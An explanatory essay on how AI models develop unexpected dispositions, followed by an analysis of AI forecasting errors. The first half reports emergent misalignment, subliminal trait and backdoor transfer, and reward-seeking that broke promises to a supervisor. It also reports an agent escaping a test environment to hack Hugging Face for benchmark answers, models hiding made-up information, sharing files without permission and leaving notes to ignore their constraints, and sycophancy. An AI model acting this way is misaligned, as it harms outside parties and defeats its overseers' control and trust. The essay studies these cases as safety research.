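A working exploit proves that a model can write one, but a single answer can't prove that a model is honest, because a disposition is how the model behaves across many situations, most of which its developer will never see. An accountant may be scrupulous with clients' money and still exaggerate her own expenses, and an inspector who checked only the clients' accounts would miss the exaggeration.

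Developers also have no established scaling law for how models behave. A developer knows the likely direction in which a model's abilities will change, but it can't assume that its next model will be more honest than the last, as Claude Fable 5.1 showed. Ganguli and colleagues did find that toxic text became steadily more common as models grew, but such a trend may not last once the developer changes the later stages of training, which strongly influence an assistant's behaviour.

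A small amount of training can also change many dispositions at once. Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) measured this for 24 traits, including cooperation, spitefulness and power-seeking, in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*. They tried to strengthen one trait at a time in three open-weight models, using instructions, examples in the prompt, fine-tuning on 50 examples, or reinforcement learning. They then tested each model on all 24 traits. When the training or prompting worked, the other traits typically changed about a quarter as much as the intended one.

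Some of the side effects were unwelcome. Fine-tuning a model to be more cooperative made it more willing to comply with harmful requests and more inclined to punish people. It also made the model less agreeable and less caring towards users, the opposite of what we would expect from human psychology. Models that learned to claim they were sentient often became more power-seeking. The side effects of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning had a correlation of only 0.42, so a developer could get a noticeably different model by changing the training method, even with the same goal.

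### Insecure code and bad advice

Betley and colleagues reported the best-known case of this kind in 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with Python programming, each paired with an answer containing a security flaw. The model learned to write insecure code, as expected, but it also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. The researchers called this emergent misalignment, though "emergent" does not refer to model size here. The effect was strongest in GPT-4o and one of Alibaba's Qwen programming models, according to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025).

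No one could have predicted the problem by inspecting only the code. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) recounts that the wider misalignment largely disappeared when Betley and colleagues presented nearly identical flawed code as material for a security course, which changed the apparent intention behind it. Betley and colleagues also trained a model to write insecure code only when the prompt contained a certain trigger. Hunter and colleagues note that this model was misaligned only when the trigger was present, so a tester who didn't know the trigger would have found nothing wrong.

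In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a study from OpenAI, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues showed that the effect extends well beyond code. They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, and fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o on right or wrong answers. Only wrong answers caused broad misalignment, and they did so in every field. For example, a model fine-tuned only on bad advice about cars gave robbing a bank as its first suggestion when a user asked for ways to make money quickly. Subtly wrong advice had a slightly stronger effect than absurdly wrong advice, which is a problem for developers because subtle errors are harder to notice in training data.

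The researchers also used reinforcement learning to reward OpenAI's o3-mini for wrong answers, and this too caused misalignment. A reward is only a number, so it contains far less information than 6,000 written answers. Wang and colleagues took this as a sign that the model already has some representation of the broader bad behaviour, which makes it easy to bring out.

The researchers looked for that representation with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity down into separate features. Of 2.1 million features, they picked the 1,000 that had become most active after the harmful training, then strengthened each one in the original model. They narrowed these down to ten that strongly controlled misalignment. The most important, which they called the "toxic persona", was active in every misaligned model they examined. Strengthening it made ordinary GPT-4o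 misaligned, and suppressing it made the misaligned models behave better.

This suggests that harmful training changes which character a model imitates. A model learns to imitate many kinds of characters during pretraining. Training it to give bad advice can easily shift it towards a character who would give such advice, and that character has other bad habits. Later experiments support this explanation. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* found that four unrelated kinds of harmful training relied on the same small part of a model's internal activity. Blocking that part throughout fine-tuning cut the rate of misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0.0%. Adding it to a model that had received no harmful training raised the rate to as much as 45.4%.

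All these researchers used deliberately bad data, so their results don't show that ordinary training has the same effect. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) traced the features to web pages about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on those pages did not reliably cause misalignment, but fine-tuning on questions and answers generated from the same content did. Wang and colleagues studied models that had learned to cheat on real programming tasks and found more deception and sabotage of oversight, but no broad misalignment.

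Emergent misalignment is also fairly easy to reverse. Fine-tuning on about 200 good examples fully suppressed it in the model that had learned to write insecure code. Monitoring the toxic persona feature sometimes revealed misalignment before ordinary tests did. But developers have to suspect a problem before they look for such a feature or try to correct a model. Removing suspicious training data beforehand does not fully prevent misalignment either. Balcells Obeso and colleagues at Anthropic showed in October 2026 that data can pass safety screening and still make a model misaligned.

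### Traits hidden in lists of numbers

Training data can even change a disposition when it has no apparent connection to it. Cloud and colleagues discovered this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) describes the procedure, which has three steps:

1. Researchers give a "teacher" model an instruction such as "You love cats", then have it continue lists of numbers. They discard any output that refers to the trait.
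2. They fine-tune a "student", which starts as a copy of the same model without the instruction, on 10,000 of these lists.
3. They ask the student 50 questions such as "What is your favorite animal?" and count how often it shows the trait.

The student model often acquires the teacher model's preference, even though it was fine-tuned only on numbers such as "845, 778, 982". *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) quotes a student that answered "Purrfect! Cats, of course!" Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and also showed it in a small Qwen model.

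Later researchers have worked out much of the mechanism. An instruction to love cats shifts the teacher's internal activity in a particular direction, which slightly changes the numbers it writes. Because the student starts with the same weights, learning to write those numbers pushes its own activity in the same direction. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) describes a finding that the transfer depends on "divergence tokens", the rare places in the lists where teachers with different traits would have chosen different numbers. Leaving those tokens out of training mostly prevents the transfer.

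This matters to developers because much training text is now machine-written. Neither a filter for dangerous knowledge nor a human reader would find anything to remove from a list of numbers. The main protection is that the effect is most consistent when teacher and student come from the same original model, but *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) cites work in which traits passed between different models when the training questions covered a broad range of subjects.

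*Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that more serious traits than a fondness for cats can spread in this way. A student model learned to cheat in a chess game from 100,000 number sequences written by a teacher that cheated. Another student picked up a backdoor, a hidden habit of switching to French after a woman's name. These were deliberate demonstrations, and the chess student learned from the teacher's probabilities for its top 32 options at each step, which carry much more information than the numbers alone. The size of the effect in ordinary training is uncertain. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to LoRA, a popular fine-tuning method that saves compute by training only a small set of added weights.

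### Learning to please the grader

Models can develop unwanted dispositions without unusual training data. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a grader, which is a program or another model, scores each attempt. A model can earn high scores by doing what its developer wants, or by working out what the grader will reward and doing that. Both approaches produce the same answers as long as the grader rewards what the developer wants.

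*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) describes a way to measure reward-seeking in models. Researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI took checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that was meant to improve its abilities and included no safety training. They made two copies of each checkpoint and fine-tuned them on thousands of invented articles, memos and textbooks. One copy's documents said that the grader rewards finishing a task at any cost while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other copy's documents said the reverse.

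Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but it could not finish its programming task without that tool. The table gives the share of attempts in which each copy broke the promise.

| Checkpoint | Told that the grader rewards finishing | Told that the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

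The late checkpoint's honesty depended mostly on what it believed the grader would reward, and it often said so in its written reasoning. A model that cared only about what OpenAI's leadership wanted would have shown a difference in the opposite direction.

The researchers repeated the experiment with harmless choices of programming style, such as single or double quotation marks, and averaged the results over 14 sets of coding tasks. As training progressed, the checkpoints increasingly sided with the grader against users and OpenAI's leadership. When the documents set two other authorities against each other, such as users and European law, the preference changed comparatively little, so the model had not simply become more obedient to any authority it read about. A model trained to cheat for reward shifted towards the grader by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the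 unmodified version.

A developer could miss this disposition, because a model that acts to please the grader has an incentive to do well on tests of honesty. Training against bad behaviour may also fail to remove the disposition. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account by the same team, explains that such training may change only the model's beliefs about what earns a reward. In one example it gives, a user asked for a random odd number, a stray block of data mentioned a grader that rewarded even numbers, and the model answered 4.

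The results come from coding tasks and from checkpoints without safety training, so they don't describe the o3 that OpenAI released. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried the same method on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. Reinforcement learning evidently doesn't always produce a model that seeks to please its grader. It is not yet clear which differences between the two models or their training explain the different results.

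### Two chatbots that surprised their makers

Unforeseen dispositions have also appeared in released products. In February 2023, Microsoft added a chatbot to its search engine, Bing. Within days, users published conversations in which it became hostile or emotional. In a two-hour exchange with the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose, it declared its love for him and urged him to leave his wife. Microsoft said that sessions of 15 or more questions could prompt answers in a tone it hadn't intended, and that it hadn't fully envisioned people using the chatbot for social entertainment. Microsoft soon limited sessions to five questions.

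On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and ChatGPT began to flatter users excessively and endorse their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. In a public post-mortem, it explained that the update had done well on its standard tests and that the small group of users who had tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway and later called this the wrong decision.

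Flattery was a well-known problem by then, but none of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases measured it. OpenAI therefore had to weigh the testers' unease against good scores on everything it did measure. The cause was also hard to foresee. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that, together, these changes had weakened the main reward that kept flattery in check.

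### Agents that went further than anyone intended

The consequences can be more serious when a model acts on its own for hours. In July 2026, OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model on ExploitGym, the benchmark of software flaws that Anthropic had used to test Mythos Preview. OpenAI had loosened the usual safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. An agent running on these models escaped its test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to obtain the benchmark's hidden answers.

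Many headlines said that the agent had gone rogue. *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) quotes Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor at the University of Surrey, who disagreed. "It was asked to do something, and it did it," he said, adding that it had basically cheated. Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, replied that "rogue" is a fair word for behaviour so far from what OpenAI intended, even if the model had no malicious goals. Hacking another company was not an acceptable way to complete the task.

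Woodward is probably right that the agent was only pursuing its task, but its conduct was still surprising. Two employees may both want to win a contract, yet only one of them would burgle a competitor's office to do it. How far a model will go to complete a task is itself a disposition, and OpenAI evidently misjudged it. Other experts put more blame on the company's precautions. Stephen Casper of Harvard said the test seemed poorly isolated and monitored. Although better isolation would have prevented the break-in, OpenAI would not have learned any sooner what the agent was inclined to do.

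The known damage was limited. Hugging Face said that the intruder had reached several credentials and some internal datasets, but it found no evidence of changes to its public models. Anthropic disclosed in the same month that its models had also hacked into three organisations during testing, according to ABC News' *OpenAI flags concerning new AI behavior* (2026).

In September 2026, OpenAI published reports on six more cases of unexpected or concerning behaviour, all of which it had found during training or evaluation. In some, models made up information they could not find and planned to hide this from the user. In others, they shared files or communicated with each other without permission. *‘Be Transparent Only If Asked’* (Pearl, 2026) reports that an unreleased model sometimes wrote notes telling its future self to ignore its constraints. OpenAI found only 27 such notes and saw no obvious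 way they would have raised the model's score. If that is right, even a developer that understood its rewards perfectly would not have expected the notes.

OpenAI released the reports with a new policy of publishing such cases promptly, even before it can explain or fix them. Outsiders get examples to study, but they can't tell from them how common the behaviour is. Twenty-seven notes would be much more alarming in a hundred training sessions than in ten million. The process is also voluntary and internal, as the analyst Lian Jye Su told the Associated Press, so OpenAI decides which cases are worth reporting.

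### Unknown abilities and unknown dispositions

A developer can be wrong about a model's abilities, its dispositions or both. The table gives an example of each combination.

| | Disposition known | Disposition unknown |
|---|---|---|
| **Ability known** | By April 2026, Anthropic knew that Mythos Preview could write exploits and that early versions were sometimes reckless. It restricted access. | OpenAI was measuring its models' ability to hack, but did not expect an agent to attack another company. |
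| **Ability unknown** | A familiar, well-behaved assistant turns out to be good at something nobody had tested, such as reading old ciphers. | When Anthropic's staff first used Mythos Preview, they knew neither how well it could hack nor how reckless it could be. |

A model with both an unknown ability and an unknown disposition is the most dangerous in principle, because its developer has no reason to add safeguards against the ability or to watch for the behaviour. The same reinforcement learning that makes a model better at long tasks may also teach it to please the grader or cut corners, so the two may occur together more often than they would if they were independent. Suppose that one new model in ten has a dangerous ability its developer missed, and one in ten has a harmful disposition its developer missed. Only one model in 100 would have both if the two were independent, but one in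 20 would if half the models with a missed ability also had a missed disposition.

Known abilities with unknown dispositions may cause more trouble for now. Companies give an agent access to their computers, money and customers because they know it is capable. If it also tends to cheat, it may succeed before anyone notices, whereas a weak model would mostly fail. The Hugging Face incident fits this description, as do several cases OpenAI disclosed in September. Knowing about the ability still helps, because it gives the developer a reason to isolate the model during tests.

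Developers can also often correct a bad disposition faster than they can remove an ability. They can train the disposition away or return to an earlier version of the model, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o in a few days. An ability is harder to remove without making the model less useful, but testers can often check whether the removal worked by trying to bring the ability back. They have no equally good check for a disposition, because a model that behaves well in tests may only have learned to recognise them.

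### Whether misuse makes disposition irrelevant

Some people might object that dispositions hardly matter, because a malicious user already intends harm and needs only the model's abilities. This argument is strong for open-weight models, which anyone can retrain. Hunter and colleagues cite research in which a few harmful examples were enough to undo a model's safety training, so good behaviour at release offers little protection once the weights are public.

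The argument is weaker for models that companies run on their own computers. Outsiders can't freely change the weights of such a model, so its tendency to refuse harmful requests remains a safeguard, along with filters and account bans. If a model refuses 99% of requests for help with an attack, criminals need many more attempts than if it refuses half, and the company has more chances to notice them. An unforeseen change in disposition can weaken this safeguard. A company that tried to make its assistant more cooperative could also make it more willing to help criminals, as happened with the fine-tuned models in Hunter and colleagues' experiments.

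Models can also cause harm when nobody is trying to misuse them. The users or testers had ordinary aims when an agent broke into Hugging Face and when ChatGPT encouraged people's impulsive plans. In both cases, the harm came from the model's own tendencies. Unlike an unforeseen ability, which is dangerous when somebody wants to misuse it, an unforeseen disposition can be dangerous without any such intent, provided the model has enough ability and access to act on it.

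### Predicting which traits will spread

Hunter and colleagues tested whether the side effects they measured were predictable. They described the traits and the experiment to Claude Opus 5.5 and asked it how fine-tuning for each trait would affect the others. Its forecasts correlated with the results at about 0.35 at best. Forecasts based on which traits go together in people did about as well, at 0.32. When asked to predict the direction of their own changes, the models were right 60% of the time.

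People did no better in a public contest that the team ran before releasing its data. megasilverfist (2026) reports in *Quine can predict cross-propensity spillover. (imperfectly but significantly better than chance)* that the top score was 0.36, and the highest possible score was about 0.85. The winning entry left many predictions blank, and its score falls to 0.28 if each blank counts as a prediction of no effect.

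By far the best predictor of the side effects was how the same fine-tuning affected other models, with a correlation of 0.71. So the side effects follow a pattern that different models share, though no available theory predicts it well. Hunter and colleagues ran each combination only once and used models with short, simple training, so a frontier developer's results could be more or less predictable.

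Other researchers are looking for mathematical laws behind such changes. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, showed that an equation from evolutionary biology also describes how a trait spreads during reinforcement learning:

ΔT = Cov(ω, s)

Here s is 1 if an answer shows the trait and 0 if it doesn't, and T is the average of s over all the answers the model might give. ω is the factor by which one training step multiplies an answer's probability. Cov is the covariance, which is positive if answers with the trait tend to become more likely. Biologists use the same equation, named after George Price, to calculate how natural selection changes a trait from one generation to the next.

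Suppose that 20% of a model's answers flatter the user, and that flattering answers are correct slightly more often than others. The reward depends only on correctness, but a training step makes each flattering answer 10% more likely on average. The covariance is then 0.2 × 1.1 − 0.2 = 0.02, so flattery rises from 20% to 22%. If every step multiplied flattery by 1.1, it would reach 52% after ten steps. If no answer flattered the user at the start, s would always be 0 and flattery could not spread.

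Soubki and colleagues tested this on a Qwen model with 0.5 billion weights. They gave it multiple-choice arithmetic questions along with another person's suggested answer, and rewarded it only for answering correctly. The share of suggestions that were right varied from 10% to 90% between runs. They then measured how far a wrong suggestion could sway the model, and the equation closely matched how this changed during training.

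The equation is better at explaining a change than at forecasting one. To calculate ω, the researchers needed the model from both before and after the training step. They also had to decide in advance to measure flattery, so a developer could use the equation to monitor known traits during training but not to discover new ones.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, published on December 3, 2026, examines why particular traits spread. Van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, who come from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, use a framework called Trait Selection Decomposition to measure the separate training pressures that make a trait more or less common. They hope that developers who know which pressure causes a bad trait can change the training behind it.

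The framework also predicts that, with the same amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, including reward-seeking, which means trying to do whatever the grader rewards. If 10,000 practice attempts are spread evenly over ten kinds of task, a trick that works on only one kind can earn a reward in at most 1,000 attempts. If the same attempts cover 1,000 kinds of task, such a trick can earn a reward in at most ten, while working out what the grader rewards may earn a reward in all 10,000. *Physics of RL*, an earlier post, reached a similar conclusion using a toy mathematical model, in which reward-seeking could come to dominate even if it was very rare at first, as long as the training was varied enough. The experiments on o3 and Olmo 3 can't settle whether this happens in large models, because a direct test would have to compare training runs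 that use the same compute and differ only in variety.

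## Whether surprises have been mostly upward or downward

Hardly anyone publishes numerical forecasts of how a new model will behave, so there is little record of how often dispositions have surprised people. The record for abilities is much better because, since about 2019, researchers and forecasting organisations have asked people to predict what AI will be able to do by a certain date, and many of those dates have passed.

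### What counts as a surprise

A surprise here is the gap between a dated forecast and the outcome. It is upward if AI did better than the forecast or reached a milestone earlier, and downward if it did worse or took longer. Scores on some benchmarks have risen quickly. On Tier 4 of FrontierMath, the hardest part of Epoch AI's mathematics benchmark, the best score rose from about 5% in July 2025 to 97.6% in September 2026. On the Remote Labor Index, which gives AI agents real freelance projects, the best score rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 41.3% in November 2026. These rises count as surprises only if someone had forecast lower scores beforehand.

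For FrontierMath's main set of problems, the direction of the surprise depends on whose forecast one uses. Epoch AI analysed a survey in which 421 people predicted the best score at the end of 2025. Their median forecast was 40%, and the outcome was 40.7%. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) recalls forecasting in August 2025 that the score would reach only 32% by the end of 2026. The score passed 32% a year early and stood at 94% by September 2026. The 2025 result was therefore an upward surprise for Todd, no surprise for the typical survey respondent, and a downward surprise for anyone who had forecast 60%.

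The record can't include abilities that nobody thought to ask about.

### Forecasts that were too low

In August 2021, the Berkeley computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt and his research group set up a forecasting contest with cash prizes. One question concerned MATH, a benchmark of high-school competition problems on which the best model then scored 6.9%. The forecasters predicted that the best score would be 12.7% by June 30, 2022, but it was 50.3%. They had not expected a score above 50% until 2025, and Steinhardt had found even that forecast surprisingly high. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, they predicted 57% and the best score was about 68%.

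The record MATH score came out on the last day of the forecast period. A day earlier, the best score was still about 7%, so the same forecast would have looked slightly too high. The contest's software also limited how much uncertainty forecasters could express. But another group, whom Steinhardt paid separately and who had no such limit, gave only about a one-in-four chance to a score above 50.3% even by 2026.

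Some forecasts improved after this. Steinhardt published his own for June 2023, and the MATH and MMLU results both fell well within his expected range, with MATH slightly below his central estimate. But the contest's forecasters again predicted far too low a score on MMLU.

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute began a larger test, a tournament on threats to humanity with 169 participants. Some were experts in the relevant fields, and others were "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting world events. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* checked the first 38 questions to be settled, four of which concerned AI benchmarks. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened.

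| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The four questions were far from independent, because better language models raise all four scores at once. The results are therefore closer to one large surprise than to four separate ones. If the questions had been independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would have implied a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four things would happen, and the experts' a chance of about 1 in 500.

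The forecasters overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air in 2024, so they were not simply pessimistic about technology. The superforecasters' median forecast was 0.32 million tonnes and the experts' was 0.60 million, but the actual amount was 0.01 million.

Surveys of AI researchers give less direct evidence, since they mostly ask about a milestone that is still in the future. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports when researchers expected a 50% chance of machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people. The date was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2060 in the 2022 survey and 2047 in the 2023 survey. ChatGPT was released between the last two. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) found an earlier shift in the other direction among people who answered both a previous survey and one in 2019. Their date moved from 2062 to 2076,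 but the group was small and the change was not statistically significant.

AI solved a major open problem in mathematics decades earlier than the median forecast in one survey. According to Todd, more than 1,000 AI researchers surveyed in December 2024 gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving such a problem, for example one of the Millennium Prize problems. OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of these in September 2026. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of solving such a problem by the end of 2027.

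More recent panels have also been too cautious. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert expected AI to reach 33% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a competitive programming test, by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that, in spring 2026, the median expert expected AI to be able to complete 3.4-hour software tasks 80% of the time by the end of the year. Before that survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview.

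### Forecasts that were too high

The best-known downward surprises concern products and jobs. In 2019, Elon Musk said that Tesla would have more than a million self-driving taxis on the road in 2020, but it had none by the end of that year. In 2016, the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would read scans better than they could within five years, but hospitals still employ and train radiologists.

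AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five prominent predictions by September 2026 and counted four as misses, including Hinton's. The other three misses were that AI would write 90% of code by 2025, that it would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. The one success was the Olympiad gold medal, to which the superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance.

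The most careful evidence of a downward surprise comes from a trial that METR ran between February and June 2025. Sixteen experienced programmers listed 246 tasks from open-source projects they already worked on, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, but tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). Afterwards, they still believed AI had made them about 20% faster.

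Starting in August 2025, METR tried to repeat the experiment with newer tools and 57 programmers, ten of them from the first trial. METR (2026) estimated that AI reduced completion times by 18% for the returning programmers and by 4% for the new ones, but both confidence intervals included no effect. METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI, and between 30% and 50% said they had held back some tasks for this reason.

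In METR's later experiment, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to speed up a program that fine-tunes a model, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight. This is good evidence that the tools improved quickly in 2026, but because everyone used AI, the experiment can't show how fast people would have been without it.

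Another way to see the downward side is to look at forecasts by people who expected fast progress. Half the respondents to the survey of 421 people expected AI to outperform humans at every task by 2030. Their median forecasts for the end of 2025 were fairly good:

| Measure | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research, where 1 is the human expert baseline) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
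| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (security challenges) | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified (changes to software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who named technology as the country's most important problem | 2% | 0.6% |

Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, wrote that there had been fairly compelling arguments for very fast progress in 2025. For example, models might have been completing eight-hour programming tasks half the time by August. This did not happen, and there was no very large jump. But the length of task that models could complete was doubling every 135 days, compared with about 210 days historically, which is equivalent to growing by a factor of 6.5 in a year instead of 3.3. Progress in 2025 was therefore an upward surprise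 for anyone who had extended the long-run trend, though it was slower than expected by people who had thought a sudden leap likely.

### Timelines that moved both ways

The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, has publicly revised its views more often than most. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (April 2025) described a scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. They considered 2027 the most likely single year, but their median dates were later. The two can differ. If someone gives 25% to 2027, 20% to 2028, 15% to 2029 and spreads the other 40% thinly over later years, the most likely year is 2027 but the median falls in 2029.

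In December 2025, the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the group's previous model had. Kokotajlo wrote that "things seem to be going somewhat slower than the AI 2027 scenario" (quoted in the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*). Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) calculated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and later raised the figure to about 75%.

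The forecast timelines then began to shorten again. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. The automated coder milestone is the point at which an AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead barely changed their dates in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026) and said they felt somewhat more confident in them.

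The sharpest change came less than three months later. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI itself caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, concluded that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast, which put reality five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. All of them now expected AI that could replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed development. In August, even Kokotajlo, who had the shortest timelines in the group, had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

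Most of this history can't yet count as a series of surprises, because the milestones have not arrived. The speed-up is an exception, because the group's model implied a forecast for it. Even with Kokotajlo's assumptions, the model gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up of at least 1.7 by November 2026. But the measured speed-up is itself an estimate. METR would not have been surprised if Anthropic's overall pace were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times its historical rate. METR also said that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations. If the true speed-up is close to 1.3, the model was much less wrong than it now appears.

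### Why the record points both ways

AI often improves faster on tests than in practical use. The funder Open Philanthropy (2023) analyzed 69 settled questions from a tournament on AI progress and found no overall bias in the forecasts. Forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. Some of those measures are poor indicators of AI progress. One, for example, covered supercomputers that mostly run scientific simulations.

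Later evidence from workplaces fits the same pattern. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) studied 718 firms and found that AI made programmers more productive at writing code, but the firms' software output did not rise to match. When programmers used AI agents, their colleagues spent longer reviewing each change and sent more changes back. A forecast of a firm's output based on its programmers' speed would therefore have been too optimistic, even if it had predicted their speed perfectly.

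But revenue measures real use, and forecasters have underestimated it. Todd notes that superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined yearly revenue rate of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and that the rate had reached $100 billion by July. Even the AI 2027 scenario put the largest AI company's yearly revenue at $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning at a rate of about $65 billion. The difference between tests and real use therefore explains some of the downward surprises, but not the whole pattern.

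Selective memory could also make upward surprises seem more common than they are. People remember the Olympiad gold medal better than a benchmark that rose about as much as expected. The best way to avoid this bias is to count every question that forecasters answered in advance. The Forecasting Research Institute did this for its tournament, and results on all four AI benchmarks still exceeded expectations, so selective memory can't explain that result.

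Publicity probably explains more of the record of downward surprises. A prediction that radiologists will be obsolete in five years gets far more attention than one that they will use better software, so a list of famous predictions contains many extreme ones. AI Forecast Ledger deliberately collects the most publicized predictions. Such lists also count a prediction that comes true a year late the same as one that never comes true. Todd found that AI company leaders had been only slightly too optimistic over the previous 18 months. Events they predicted would happen in six months tended to take six to 18 months.

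Forecasters have also been slow to adjust to faster progress, which explains much of the recent upward error. Todd says that in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so many of his forecasts fell about halfway between the old trend and the new one. Progress stayed on the new trend, so those forecasts were too low. Ajeya Cotra came third among the 421 survey respondents, but in early 2026 had to abandon a forecast of models' time horizons within seven weeks of making it. Planned Obsolescence (2026), Cotra's blog, describes another prediction from that January, that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal in 2026. By the summer this also looked wrong, though when Cotra checked, the case was more ambiguous than it had seemed.

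Forecasters who are slow to correct their forecasts will underestimate progress while it accelerates and overestimate it if it slows. The upward surprises of 2025 and 2026 are therefore good evidence that progress sped up, but weaker evidence that forecasters will still be too cautious in 2027. Those who have just sharply shortened their timelines could turn out to have overestimated progress.

AI models have mostly scored higher on benchmarks than superforecasters and typical experts forecast. People who expected fast progress have both overestimated and underestimated it, and famous predictions about jobs and products have usually come true late or not at all.

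### Why the size of upward errors matters for safety

Forecasting errors that balance on average can still leave people unprotected. In the survey of 421 people, respondents overestimated public concern about technology and underestimated AI's performance on security challenges. These errors would partly cancel in an average over all the questions, but lower public concern than expected does not protect anyone from hackers.

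The survey's median respondent also gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its own rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks from "medium" to "high" in 2025, which it did. Epoch AI thinks respondents mainly underestimated how much models could help non-experts. On both this question and the Cybench one, some had also expected companies to avoid reporting alarming results. Two questions are too few to establish a general bias about dangerous abilities, but both errors were of a kind that tends to leave society less prepared.

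The same reasoning applies to forecasts of when a dangerous ability will arrive. Suppose a developer plans to have safeguards ready on the forecast date. If the ability arrives late, the safeguards sit idle for a while. If it arrives early, the model is unprotected until they are ready. When the errors follow a bell curve centred on zero with standard deviation σ, the average unprotected time is

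σ/√(2π) ≈ 0.4σ.

An unbiased forecaster whose errors have a standard deviation of three months leaves the model unprotected for 1.2 months on average. For an unbiased forecaster with a standard deviation of 12 months, the average is 4.8 months. The chance that the ability arrives more than a year before the forecast date is 16% for the second forecaster and about 1 in 30,000 for the first.

A developer can compensate by preparing early. If each unprotected month costs k times as much as a month of idle safeguards, the total expected cost is lowest when the safeguards are ready on the date by which

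P(the ability has already arrived) = 1/(1 + k).

At that date, the expected cost of waiting slightly longer equals the saving. If an unprotected month costs 19 times as much as a month of early protection, the developer should be ready when the chance is 5%. That is about five months before the central estimate for the better forecaster and about 20 months before it for the worse one. Larger forecasting errors therefore make safety more expensive even when nothing goes wrong, because the developer has to be ready earlier.

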